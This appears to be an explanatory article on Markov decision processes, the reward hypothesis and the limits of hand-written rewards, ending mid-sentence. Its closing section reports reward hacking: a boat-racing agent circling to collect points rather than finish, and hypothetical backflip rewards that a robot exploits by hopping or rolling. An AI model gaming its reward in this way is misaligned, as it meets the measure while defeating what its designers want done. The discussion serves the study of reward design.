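# Reinforcement learning with human feedback: Markov decision processes and the limits of hand-written rewards

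## What is a Markov decision process?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that makes decisions) learns by trial and error how to behave. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. Programmers usually write the rule that produces those numbers. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, the numbers come from people who watch what the agent does and judge it. In both cases, researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which specifies the situations the agent can be in, the actions it can take, where each action leads, the reward for each step, and how much less a reward counts the later it arrives.

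The widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) has a chapter on the framework, titled *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. Sutton and Barto trace the framework to optimal control and to statistical work on sequential sampling that began in the 1930s. The earliest use of it for reinforcement learning that they know of is from 1969.

### The elements

The usual toy example in reinforcement learning is a grid world, a board of squares on which an agent moves one square at a time. A simple grid world is a corridor of fifteen squares, numbered 0 to 14, with a robot that starts on square 3. Square 0 holds a prize worth 1, square 14 holds a prize worth 5, and the run ends when the robot reaches either.

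**S** is the set of states. A state is the information that the next transition and reward depend on. Here that information is the number of the robot's square, so there are fifteen states.

**A** is the set of actions: left and right.

**T** is the transition function. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the robot lands in state s′ if it takes action a in state s; the vertical bar means "given". On a dry floor, T(4|3, right) = 1. On a wet floor, the wheels might spin in place one time in four, so T(4|3, right) = 0.75 and T(3|3, right) = 0.25. For any state and action, the probabilities of all possible next states add up to 1. The examples below assume a dry floor unless stated otherwise.

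**R** is the reward function. R(s, a, s′) is the number the robot receives for taking action a in state s and landing in s′. Stepping from square 1 to square 0 earns 1, stepping from 13 to 14 earns 5, and every other move earns 0. The reward is always a single number, even when the state is a long list of measurements. Sutton and Barto give the example of a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes a useful chemical. Its state might combine many sensor readings with a list of ingredients, while its reward is the rate of production. The framework assumes that the designer can express a goal through such numbers, and a body of research examines that assumption.

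**γ** (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay.

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) writes a Markov decision process as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. Other papers also specify where the agent starts. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) includes a single start state s₀, which is square 3 in the corridor. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) uses a distribution D over possible start states, which suits a task that begins somewhere different each time.

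A run starts at step 0 with the robot in state s₀. The robot picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, where it picks again at step 1, and so on. The steps can be any successive decision points, even if they are unevenly spaced in time, and the actions can be anything from setting a motor's voltage to choosing a graduate school.

### What a state has to contain

"Markov" means that the current state and action must determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, so that knowing the earlier history would not change them. Sutton and Barto describe this as a restriction on the state, not on the decision process. The same corridor can meet the requirement or fail it, depending on what the designer includes in the state.

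The square number has the Markov property. Suppose the designer instead uses the picture from an onboard camera, and squares 1 to 13 all look alike. The robot sees bare corridor and moves right. This move collects the 5 if the robot has already moved right ten times from the start, but not if it is the robot's first move. The result depends on the history, so the picture is not a Markov state. Murphy (2025), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the term perceptual aliasing for views that match many different places, each of which may call for a different action. A rule that uses only the current picture has to treat all thirteen squares the same way.

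A state can also leave out something the agent did. If there is a key on square 1 and a locked door in front of square 14, moving right from square 13 gives a reward of 5 if the robot picked up the key earlier and nothing if it didn't. The square number alone no longer predicts the reward. Defining the state as both the square and whether the robot holds the key fixes this, but can make the list of states up to twice as long.

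Adding the entire past to the state always restores the Markov property, as Murphy notes, but the state soon becomes unwieldy. Engineers use approximations instead, such as keeping the last few camera frames or using a neural network that keeps a running summary of past observations. When the agent cannot observe the true state, the model becomes a *partially observable* MDP, in which the agent can keep a probability for each state it might be in. Solving these exactly usually takes too much computation.

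A Markov state makes the problem much simpler because the agent gains nothing by consulting its history. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, cite the standard theorem that some rule using only the current state does as well as any rule using the full history.

### Return and discounting

The agent's aim is to maximise the return on average, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run of behaviour:

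$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \cdots$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, at step 0, and it counts in full. The reward at step 1 is multiplied by γ, the reward at step 2 by γ², and so on.

From square 3, the robot can reach the small prize with its third move, at step 2, or the large prize with its eleventh, at step 10. Going left has a return of γ², and going right has a return of 5γ¹⁰. The two are equal when γ⁸ = 1/5, or γ ≈ 0.82. Going left has the higher return when γ is below that value, and going right does when γ is above it.

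| γ | Return from going left | Return from going right | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.14 | left |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.54 | left |
| 0.8178 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.98 | right |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.74 | right |

The corridor and the prizes are the same in every row. Some textbooks weight a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ and others by γᵏ⁻¹, but this choice multiplies the values of both plans by the same factor, so it doesn't change where they tie.

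At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, so both plans are worth nothing at square 3 and the agent has no reason to move either way. Researchers call such an agent myopic. At γ = 1, delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so a robot on square 5 loses nothing by stepping left. It can always turn round and collect the same 5 later. Murphy illustrates this with his own five-state grid, where γ = 1 gives the agent no short-term guidance and γ = 0.9 favours the shortest path. He treats γ, like the reward, as the designer's choice.

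Discounting also keeps the total reward finite. A reward of 1 at every step forever would add up to infinity, but with γ below 1 it adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the interaction continues after each step.

The effect of a discount factor depends on how long each step lasts. Knox and Stone give the example of a system with 5-millisecond steps. Even with γ as high as 0.99, a reward one second away is 200 steps off and keeps only about 13% of its weight. They also observe that γ is rarely below 0.9 when a program supplies the reward, but often is when a person supplies it.

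### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

The corridor is an *episodic* task because each run, or episode, ends at a prize and the next starts afresh. A *continuing* task, such as operating a robot with a long working life or controlling a chemical plant, has no such break. Sutton and Barto cover both with one formula by treating the end of an episode as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on.

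Whether a task is episodic or continuing can be up to the designer. Knox and Stone turned a maze of 30 squares from an episodic task into a continuing one by sending the agent back to the start whenever it reached the goal, with later rewards still counting towards earlier actions. The same change to the corridor alters the best plan at γ = 0.9. If the robot always goes left, it collects 1 every three moves, for a return of 0.81/(1 − 0.9³), or about 2.99. If it always goes right, it collects 5 every eleven moves, for a return of 1.743/(1 − 0.9¹¹), or about 2.54. Left is now better, although right was much better in the episodic version, because a shorter trip lets the robot start the next one sooner. The discount factor at which the two plans tie rises from 0.82 to about 0.93.

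Some researchers drop discounting in continuing tasks and maximise the average reward per step. On that measure right wins again, with 5/11 against 1/3.

### Policies and their values

A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The notation π(a|s) means the probability of action a in state s. For example, in the episodic corridor with γ = 0.9, the agent could follow a policy of going left on squares 1 and 2, tossing a fair coin to choose a direction on square 3, and going right on squares 4 to 13.

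The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, meaning the return averaged over the policy's coin tosses and random slips in the environment. The function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. On square 3, Q(3, left) is 0.81 and Q(3, right) is 1.743. The policy picks each direction half the time, so V(3) is the average of these two values, 1.277.

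The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average choice in that state. On square 3, going right has an advantage of about +0.47 and going left about −0.47. The advantages in a state always average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities. They also change with the policy. Once the robot always goes right on square 3, V(3) rises to 1.743 and the advantage of going right falls to zero, although the move still leads to the same prize.

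Value differs from reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with a grid of 25 squares, one of which gives a reward of 10 whenever the agent leaves it. For an agent that moves at random with γ = 0.9, the value of that square is only 8.8, because leaving it puts the agent near an edge, where each bump into the wall gives a reward of −1. Under the best policy, the square's value is 24.4 because the agent keeps returning to it.

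Nobody has to add up whole runs to find these numbers. The Bellman equation ties the value of each state to the values of the states one step away:

$$V(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s, a, s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

In this equation, V(s), the value of state s under the policy, is a sum over every action a, weighted by π(a|s), the probability that the policy picks a in s. Inside it is a sum over every possible next state s′, weighted by T(s′|s, a), the probability that a leads from s to s′. The term in brackets is the reward for that step, R(s, a, s′), plus γV(s′), the value of the next state multiplied by γ because the rewards it counts come one step later.

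On square 3 the rewards for both moves are 0, V(2) is 0.9 and V(4) is 1.937. The equation gives 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.937, which is 1.277 again. On square 13 the floor is wet, so the equation must also include the probabilities in T. Three tries in four reach the prize and end the run, and one in four leaves the robot where it was, so V(13) = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0.9 × V(13). Solving for V(13) gives about 4.84. Each state has one such equation, and with γ below 1 the whole set has exactly one solution.

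Replacing the average over actions with the maximum gives the Bellman optimality equation for the best possible behaviour. Any policy that always takes an action with the highest optimal Q is optimal. On the dry floor at γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to go right from everywhere, even from square 1. From that square, the small prize is one move away and worth 1, while the large prize is thirteen moves away and worth 5 × 0.9¹², or about 1.41, after discounting.

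A Markov decision process for a corridor is easy to solve exactly, but backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its equations would take the fastest computers of their day thousands of years, so practical methods approximate the solution.

### Learning without knowing T or R

All these calculations used T and R, which a reinforcement learning agent usually does not have, so it has to act and see what happens. In one common method, Q-learning, the agent keeps a table of guesses for Q, one for each square and direction, all zero at first. After each move it takes the reward it just received, adds γ times its best guess for the square it has reached, and shifts its old guess some of the way towards that total. If it shifts halfway each time, then the first time the robot reaches the small prize, its guess for going left from square 1 rises from 0 to 0.5. The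 next time it passes through square 2 on the way there, its guess for going left from square 2 rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225, although that move has never produced a reward itself. The value of the prize spreads back along the corridor with each run. However, a robot that always takes the action with the highest guess may settle on the small prize and never find the large one. Murphy describes a simple remedy, which is to take a random action with some small probability and the best-looking one otherwise. He also describes methods that learn T and R first and then plan with them, and others that adjust the policy directly.

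### Taking the reward out

S, A and T describe the world, and an engineer can check them by counting the squares, testing the motors and recording how often the wheels spin. But someone has to choose R, because no measurement of the corridor would show that the far prize is worth 5. If it were worth 2 instead, then with γ = 0.9, going left from square 3 would have the higher return. Sutton and Barto always treat the reward computation as external to the agent, even when the agent knows how it works, because it defines the task.

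The division is not exact, because people also choose the states and actions, as Taylor (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*. A driving agent's actions could be pressure on the pedals, torque at the tyres or the choice of where to go, and a set that is too small can exclude the best behaviour. But with R fixed, a designer can compare two sets of actions by the return that agents achieve with them, while the MDP contains nothing to check R against.

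Removing R from an MDP leaves the states, the actions, the transitions, the discount factor and the start. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, write this as MDP\R, where the backslash means "without". Abel and colleagues call it a controlled Markov process, or simply the environment E, so a full MDP is the pair (E, R). Without R, the robot in the corridor can still move and follow a policy, but there is no return, and therefore no V, Q, advantage or basis for ranking one policy above another.

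That ranking has to come from outside the MDP\R. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used expert demonstrations. They gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to write down how to weigh the different things a driver cares about against each other. Knox and Stone proposed a setting in which a human trainer watches the agent and provides the reward by signaling approval or disapproval of what it has just done.

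## Can every goal be written as a reward function?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook used for much of the last section, proposed the *reward hypothesis* in 2004, according to Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*. It states that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought ...". A scalar is a single number, so if the hypothesis is right, then for anything someone might want an agent to do, some rule for assigning numbers gives that behaviour the highest expected total.

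Whether every goal can be written as a reward function depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one fixed way of behaving, a suitable reward function exists. If it is a ranking of better and worse behaviour, one exists only when the ranking meets certain conditions, and some ordinary-sounding goals do not meet them.

### Five conditions on preferences

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over runs of behaviour and over gambles between runs, such as a 70% chance of one run and a 30% chance of another. Gambles are included because the environment and the policy can both involve chance, so choosing a policy means choosing a gamble. Preferences over gambles also contain information that a plain ranking lacks. Someone who ranks an apple above a banana and a banana above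 chocolate has not said whether they prefer the banana to a coin toss between the apple and the chocolate.

The first four conditions, or axioms, come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

*Completeness* requires that for any two gambles, a person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone torn between a career in law and one in music may violate this axiom. If they found the two equally good, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

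*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences, which a family can have when it votes on dinner. Suppose one member ranks pizza over curry over sushi, another ranks curry over sushi over pizza, and the third ranks sushi over pizza over curry. Pizza beats curry, curry beats sushi, and sushi beats pizza, each by two votes to one, so no scores for the three dishes can match the votes.

*Independence* requires that mixing the same thing into two options never changes which is better. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of nothing mixed into both options, so the axiom requires anyone who prefers the $3,000 option in the first choice to prefer it in the second. This is a version of a paradox that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953.

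*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. It fails for anyone who regards an outcome as infinitely bad, such as a parent who wouldn't accept any extra risk to a child's life for any sum of money. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that a preference of this kind needs two numbers. The agent compares the probability of disaster first and uses ordinary reward only to break ties. One number can't represent this preference, because any finite penalty becomes worth risking once its probability is low enough. Taken literally, though, the preference is so extreme that the parent could never drive the child to the cinema if staying at home were even slightly safer.

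For preferences that satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function, which gives each run a number so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected utility. This already provides a reward of a kind. At each step, the agent receives the change in utility that the step makes to the run so far. But that change can depend on everything since the start, so whoever computes it needs a complete memory of the run. The function R(s, a, s′) depends only on the current step, which makes it a *Markov reward*. To guarantee that one exists, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. In terms of a utility function u, it requires that for any step t and any two continuations A and B,

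$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[u(A) - u(B)]$$

Here t·A means step t followed by A, and γ(t) is a discount factor that may differ from step to step. Putting the same step before two continuations can shrink the difference in value between them, but it can't reverse which one is better. A person who likes variety violates this rule if they want curry for dinner after pizza for lunch, but pizza for dinner after curry for lunch. Under the rule, what they ate for lunch can't reverse which dinner is better.

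Bowling and colleagues proved that a preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward and some γ(t) reproduce it. A standard Markov decision process has one constant γ, so it can represent only some of these preferences.

A year earlier, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, had added progressively stricter conditions to the same four axioms. *Memorylessness* requires that the past never changes which of two futures from the same state is better. The lover of variety violates it if the state at dinner doesn't include what lunch was. Representing preferences that meet this condition takes two numbers for each step, a reward and a multiplier on everything that follows. *Additivity* fixes the multiplier at 1, so utility is a plain sum of rewards. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh represent discounting as a chance that the run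 ends. Someone with a cold might still prefer a good restaurant to a bad one but care less about the difference, which satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. *Path-obliviousness* is stricter still, because only the first and last states count. It suits chess and freestyle swimming, but not gymnastics or figure skating, where the judges score the whole routine.

People's choices often break these axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that how someone pursues a goal is distinct from the goal itself. That is a fair reply to the Allais gambles, since a person who sees the arithmetic may decide to change one of the two choices. It works less well for completeness, because someone who can't rank justice against mercy hasn't made a mistake that arithmetic would correct.

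Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) raise this objection in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's remark that a stick can't be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. A walk on the beach and a breakfast may likewise have no common measure, yet a reward function has to score both on a single scale. They credit reward with many of the field's best results and don't want researchers to abandon it, but they ask designers to know what they give up when they write a reward and to stay open to other ways of describing goals.

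### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel and colleagues had approached the question in 2021 from the position of a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward alone. The environment is fixed and Alice knows it. They consider only deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, and they let a task take any of three forms:

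- **A set of acceptable policies.** Measured from the start state, all the acceptable policies must share the highest value, and every other policy must have a lower one. A looser version lets the acceptable policies differ in value as long as each beats every unacceptable one.
- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave other pairs unranked.
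- **A partial ordering of runs of a fixed length.** For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

The main theorem is that for each form, there are tasks that no Markov reward expresses. One small example proves this for all three. A robot alternates between two rooms, each with a red button and a blue button, and pressing either button takes it to the other room. The task is to press a different color in each room. Of the four policies, red–blue and blue–red are acceptable, while red–red and blue–blue are not.

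Because the buttons have no effect on where the robot goes, the value of a policy splits into two separate parts. Let f(red) be the total discounted reward from pressing red on every visit to the first room, and g(red) the same for the second room, with f(blue) and g(blue) defined likewise. The value of red–blue is then f(red) + g(blue), and so on for the others. Adding up the values in pairs gives

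$$V(\text{red–blue}) + V(\text{blue–red}) = V(\text{red–red}) + V(\text{blue–blue})$$

since each side contains all four terms once. Now suppose that both mixed policies have the highest possible value, v. The left side is 2v, so the right side is 2v as well. Neither uniform policy can be worth more than v, so each must be worth exactly v. Any reward that makes both mixed policies optimal therefore makes the uniform ones optimal too. The looser version of the task fails as well, because if each mixed policy beat each uniform one, the left side would be larger than the right.

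The example also covers the other two forms, because an acceptable set is a special case of an ordering of policies and the same sum applies to two-step runs. Abel and colleagues add that changing γ or the transitions would not let a reward function express this goal. In terms of the later axioms, the example is the same case as the person who likes variety, but with buttons instead of dishes.

A more natural task with the same problem is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state is the robot's position and the robot can start on any square. If a reward function makes "always left" and "always up" both optimal, then left and up are both best moves on every square, so a robot that zigzags between them earns just as much reward even though it breaks the rule.

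Some failures are closer to technicalities. In the fifteen-square corridor, a robot that starts on square 3 and always goes right never visits squares 1 and 2. The policies "always right" and "right, except left on square 1" therefore produce identical runs, so no reward can make the first better than the second, and Alice loses nothing by accepting both.

### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. For any policy, Alice can calculate how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's value is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. The requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Alice can then use linear programming, a standard technique for solving many such inequalities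 together, to find the rewards that separate good policies from bad by the widest margin. If the widest margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

Comparing every pair of policies would take too long even for small problems. The robot makes a choice on thirteen squares of the corridor, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, deterministic policies. Suppose Alice accepts any policy that goes right on squares 3 to 13, whatever it does on squares 1 and 2, which makes four acceptable policies. The algorithm compares them only with their *fringe*, the 44 unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one on exactly one square. This is enough because changing the action in a single state can always improve a policy that isn't optimal. A chain of such improvements leads from any unacceptable policy to an optimal one, and it has to pass through the fringe to enter the acceptable set. If the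 acceptable policies beat everything on the fringe, they also beat everything earlier in the chain.

The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if the rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only a fixed list of values, such as 0 and 1, the ordering problem becomes NP-hard, so nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Abel and colleagues also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

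To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point and ran the algorithm on each set. Most environments had four states and three actions. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, and how much the acceptable policies differed. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward was higher under the looser definition, and it fell as the acceptable policies differed more.

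So the failures also occur outside specially built examples. But a random set of policies is a poor stand-in for a goal. A designer usually accepts several policies because they all lead to the same result, while a few policies drawn at random from the 81 possible with four states and three actions may have no result in common. The experiment doesn't estimate how often a real designer would run into the problem.

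### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) instead examines three families of tasks that engineers encounter in practice. It requires a reward to rank all policies correctly, not only to pick out the best one, because learning rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment. The reward must therefore also correctly rank the flawed policies that learning does find.

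The first family has several objectives, as when a self-driving taxi has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Skalse and Abate proved that a single Markov reward can replace several only if the trade-off is a weighted sum, in which a minute saved is always worth the same amount of energy. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes many sensible rules, such as improving whichever objective is doing worst, putting safety strictly first, or maximising one objective while keeping another above a minimum.

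The last of these rules can break the independence axiom. Suppose a courier must be on time at least 90% of the time and otherwise wants the cheapest route. The toll road is always on time, and the free back road is on time 80% of the time. If the courier must pick one road for every day, the toll road is the better choice. But if the courier is already going to take the toll road on half of the days, the back road is better for the other half, because the average is still 90%. Mixing the toll road equally into both options has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues construct a similar case and conclude that the hypothesis doesn't cover such goals.

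*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes a related argument about animals, whose separate drives each have a minimum to meet. It accepts that a reward function can handle changing priorities, since the state can include whatever changes them, but argues that the minimum itself is the problem. That seems right for a minimum on an average, like the courier's. But if an animal dies whenever the water in its body falls below some level, the state can include the amount of water and an ordinary reward can penalise the shortfall.

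The second family involves caution about risk. An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11, worth 5.5 on average, to a certain 5. Economists usually model caution with a function that flattens out as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 scores 2.24 and the gamble averages 1.66. If each prize ends the run, the designer can use the square roots as rewards. This fails if prizes add up over a run. Two prizes of 5 should score √10, or 3.16, but two rewards of √5 add up to 4.47. The second prize should add less than the first, but a Markov reward can't take the first prize into account.

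Skalse and Abate's theorem generalizes this. When γ is at least 0.5, any two Markov rewards that rank all conceivable runs the same way have returns that differ only by a constant factor and a constant offset. No Markov reward can therefore have a return equal to the square root or the logarithm of another's. The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including those that are impossible in a particular environment. A designer can get around it in some environments, such as one that branches like a tree and never revisits a state, but this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward may fail in a different one.

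Skalse and Abate call the third family *modal* tasks, meaning tasks that depend on what the agent could do as well as on what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to the start state, whether or not it ever does. Suppose the corridor has a one-way door between squares 7 and 8. A reward that penalises stepping onto square 8 expresses the instruction, but only while the door stays there. Skalse and Abate proved that every modal task has a suitable reward in any one environment, but no single reward works in all environments unless the modal part makes no difference. The designer would have to list every state from which return is possible, even though reinforcement learning is meant to let the agent learn in environments nobody has mapped.

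These results apply to a single Markov reward, not to reinforcement learning as a whole, and researchers have built algorithms for tasks in all three families. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, compare eleven ways to represent a goal and find that several can express more than the standard reward. These include average reward, constraints and temporal logic, which describes the order in which events should happen. They attribute much of the standard reward's appeal to how easily methods based on the Bellman equation handle it. The limits also apply when people supply the judgements. As Skalse and Abate point out, most methods that learn a reward from human data fit a single Markov reward, so they assume that the person's preferences have that form.

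### Adding memory to the state

The main reply to these counterexamples is that the designer left too much out of the state. In the two rooms, the state could include the last button pressed, with a reward of 1 whenever the robot presses the other colour. Both mixed policies would then be optimal, and the uniform ones would not. On the grid, the state could include the last move, with a reward of 1 for repeating it.

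Everyday tasks often need an extra fact in the state too, like the key to the locked door in the corridor. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the examples of a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it, and a reward for serving food only with hands that are still clean from washing. For longer conditions, researchers use a *reward machine*, a small automaton that moves between a fixed number of internal conditions as events occur and gives rewards accordingly. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) notes that adding the machine's current condition to the state has been proven to make the task Markov again.

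The first drawback is the larger number of states. *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)* (2017) describes a construction that has a new state for every combination of an original state and one condition of each automaton. Ten yes-or-no facts can multiply the number of states by 1,024, which would take the corridor from 15 states to 15,360. An agent that keeps a table of Q values has to learn separate entries for each state.

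The second difficulty is that someone has to work out what the agent should remember. The 2019 paper argues that the usual conversion requires complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, which a learning agent does not have. Its algorithms look for the missing facts by comparing runs that earned a reward with runs that did not. The person who supplies the reward could keep track instead, and Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to designers who observe more than the agent does. But the robot still can't tell when to serve food if its own state doesn't record whether it washed its hands.

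Memory also fixes only some of the failures. It helps with the fifth axiom, which concerns the influence of the past. When a preference violates one of the first four axioms, even a reward that depends on the entire history cannot reproduce it. Memory therefore cannot rank justice against mercy, resolve the family's circular votes or make a finite penalty infinite. The courier's 90% is an average over many days, so even a complete record of today's journey would not contain it.

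### The reward for a policy you already know

A designer can still use a reward to specify one particular way of behaving. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show how to do this for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. The reward is +1 when the agent takes the policy's action and −1 when it takes any other. Skalse and Abate also observe that a Markov reward can make any such policy optimal, so they call this version of the question trivial.

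The recipe needs some care in tasks that end, because the robot can sometimes get a higher return by disobeying to prolong the run. In the corridor without its prizes, with γ = 0.9, suppose the designer wants the robot to go left on squares 1 to 3 and right on the others. If the robot obeys from square 3, it receives +1 three times before the run ends, for a return of 2.71. If it disobeys once and then obeys all the way to square 14, it receives −1 followed by +1 ten times, for a return of 4.86. Giving a reward of 0 for obedience and −1 for disobedience removes the incentive to prolong the run.

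With either version, the designer has to know the right action in every state before writing the reward. Abel and colleagues' algorithm has a similar requirement, since Alice must supply the acceptable policies. They tested one of its rewards on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that 35% of moves went sideways. Only two policies, both very cautious, were acceptable. An agent using Q-learning quickly found one of them with the designed reward, while the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire led to slightly different behaviour. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that fast learning is to be expected when the reward contains so much knowledge of the answer.

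For the corridor, that knowledge is a list of thirteen moves. For backgammon it would be a list of the best move in every position, and anyone who had it could program the moves directly, without any learning. Reinforcement learning is useful when the reward is a short description of a result, such as 5 for reaching square 14, and the agent works out the moves. The designer of such a reward has to predict which behaviour will earn the most without having seen that behaviour, and even experts often predict wrongly.

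## Why do reward functions written by experts go wrong?

People who favour human feedback often argue that some behaviours resist hand-written rewards, meaning reward functions that a designer fixes in advance as a formula or program. The argument has four premises:

1. People can recognise some behaviours without being able to define them.
2. A formula can use only what someone has measured.
3. When aims compete, the formula needs a number for how much each one counts.
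4. A strong optimiser finds the cases where the formula and the designer's intention part.

If all four hold, a designer who writes a formula for such a behaviour will probably get a different behaviour. Writing a correct formula is hard but not impossible, since anyone who already knows the right action in every state can still assign +1 to that action and −1 to any other.

### How well the premises hold up

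Most passengers can tell good driving from bad, but few could write down the difference. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) tried to draft parts of a reward for a self-driving car. They were sure that it should include the passenger's experience, but couldn't decide how to measure it. A driver who brakes late but safely can still frighten a passenger, who doesn't know whether the driver has seen the hazard. Surveys after each ride are biased and annoying, and whether the passenger books again might be better evidence.

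Knox and colleagues repeat the textbook advice to reward outcomes instead of ways of achieving them. A designer who follows it only has to define the result, not the behaviour. This works well for chess, where a designer can reward a win without defining good play, but less well for driving, where much of what people care about is how the trip went.

The agent is also indifferent to anything the formula omits. If a car's reward counts progress but not comfort, the car may learn to accelerate and brake violently. The designer can add a term for comfort, and neural networks can now extract many previously hard-to-measure quantities from camera images. But the designer must first notice the omission, and even an accurately measured quantity can be the wrong one to reward. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a car that always stops halfway averages 0.5 per trip, the same as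 a car that completes half its trips and never starts the others, although Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second car.

Weights are hard to choose because the aims are measured in different units. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, hours in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious exchange rate between these, let alone between them and a smooth ride. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money, which has been done even for the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, so cutting one person's risk of death by one in a million was worth $11.60. Another option is multi-objective reinforcement learning, which can prepare policies for many sets of weights and leave the choice until after training. The designer can then see what each set produces, but someone still has to choose one before the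 car can drive.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a well-known example from a boat-racing game, in which an agent learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A weaker learner might never have found this strategy. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when an agent gets a high reward without meeting the task objective, which is what the designer wants done. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* (2022) concludes that a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, has to meet demanding standards before it is safe to optimise, and that natural-looking simplifications of the true reward often fail them.

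In practice, though, designers watch their agents and fix the faults they see, including obvious ones like a boat going in circles. Knox and colleagues found no loopholes that blatant in published driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had already tuned the rewards to remove them. The most worrying faults are therefore those that don't show up during testing.

### Writing a reward for a backflip

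OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a backflip as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". The robot doing the backflip was Hopper, a simulated single leg with three motorised joints.

A plausible first reward function for a backflip gives one point per metre of height, one per full backward turn, and one for landing upright. A backflip half a metre high scores 0.5 + 1 + 1, or 2.5. A plain hop of the same height scores 1.5. But a flip needs a deep crouch beforehand and time to recover afterwards. If the robot can fit in two hops for every flip, the hops score 3, so it earns more by hopping on the spot than by flipping.

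The designer might respond by raising the weight on turning from 1 to 3. The flip then scores 4.5 and beats the two hops, but rolling backwards along the floor earns 3 points per turn without a jump, so two rolls in the same time earn 6. The height term omits turning, the rotation term omits leaving the ground, and the landing term omits everything before the landing. No term measures whether the movement is smooth or whether the robot stops after one flip.

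Part of the problem is that designers add reward terms together. A tutorial for Isaac Sim, a robot simulator, compares a sum of rewards to a logical "or", because the robot can earn reward from one term and ignore the others. Multiplying the terms works more like "and". If the designer multiplies height by rotation, a hop without rotation or a roll without height scores nothing. The landing is harder to include because it comes after the turn, so the state would have to record that the robot has turned.

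OpenAI's researchers spent two hours on their own version and published the code. In mathematical form, it is

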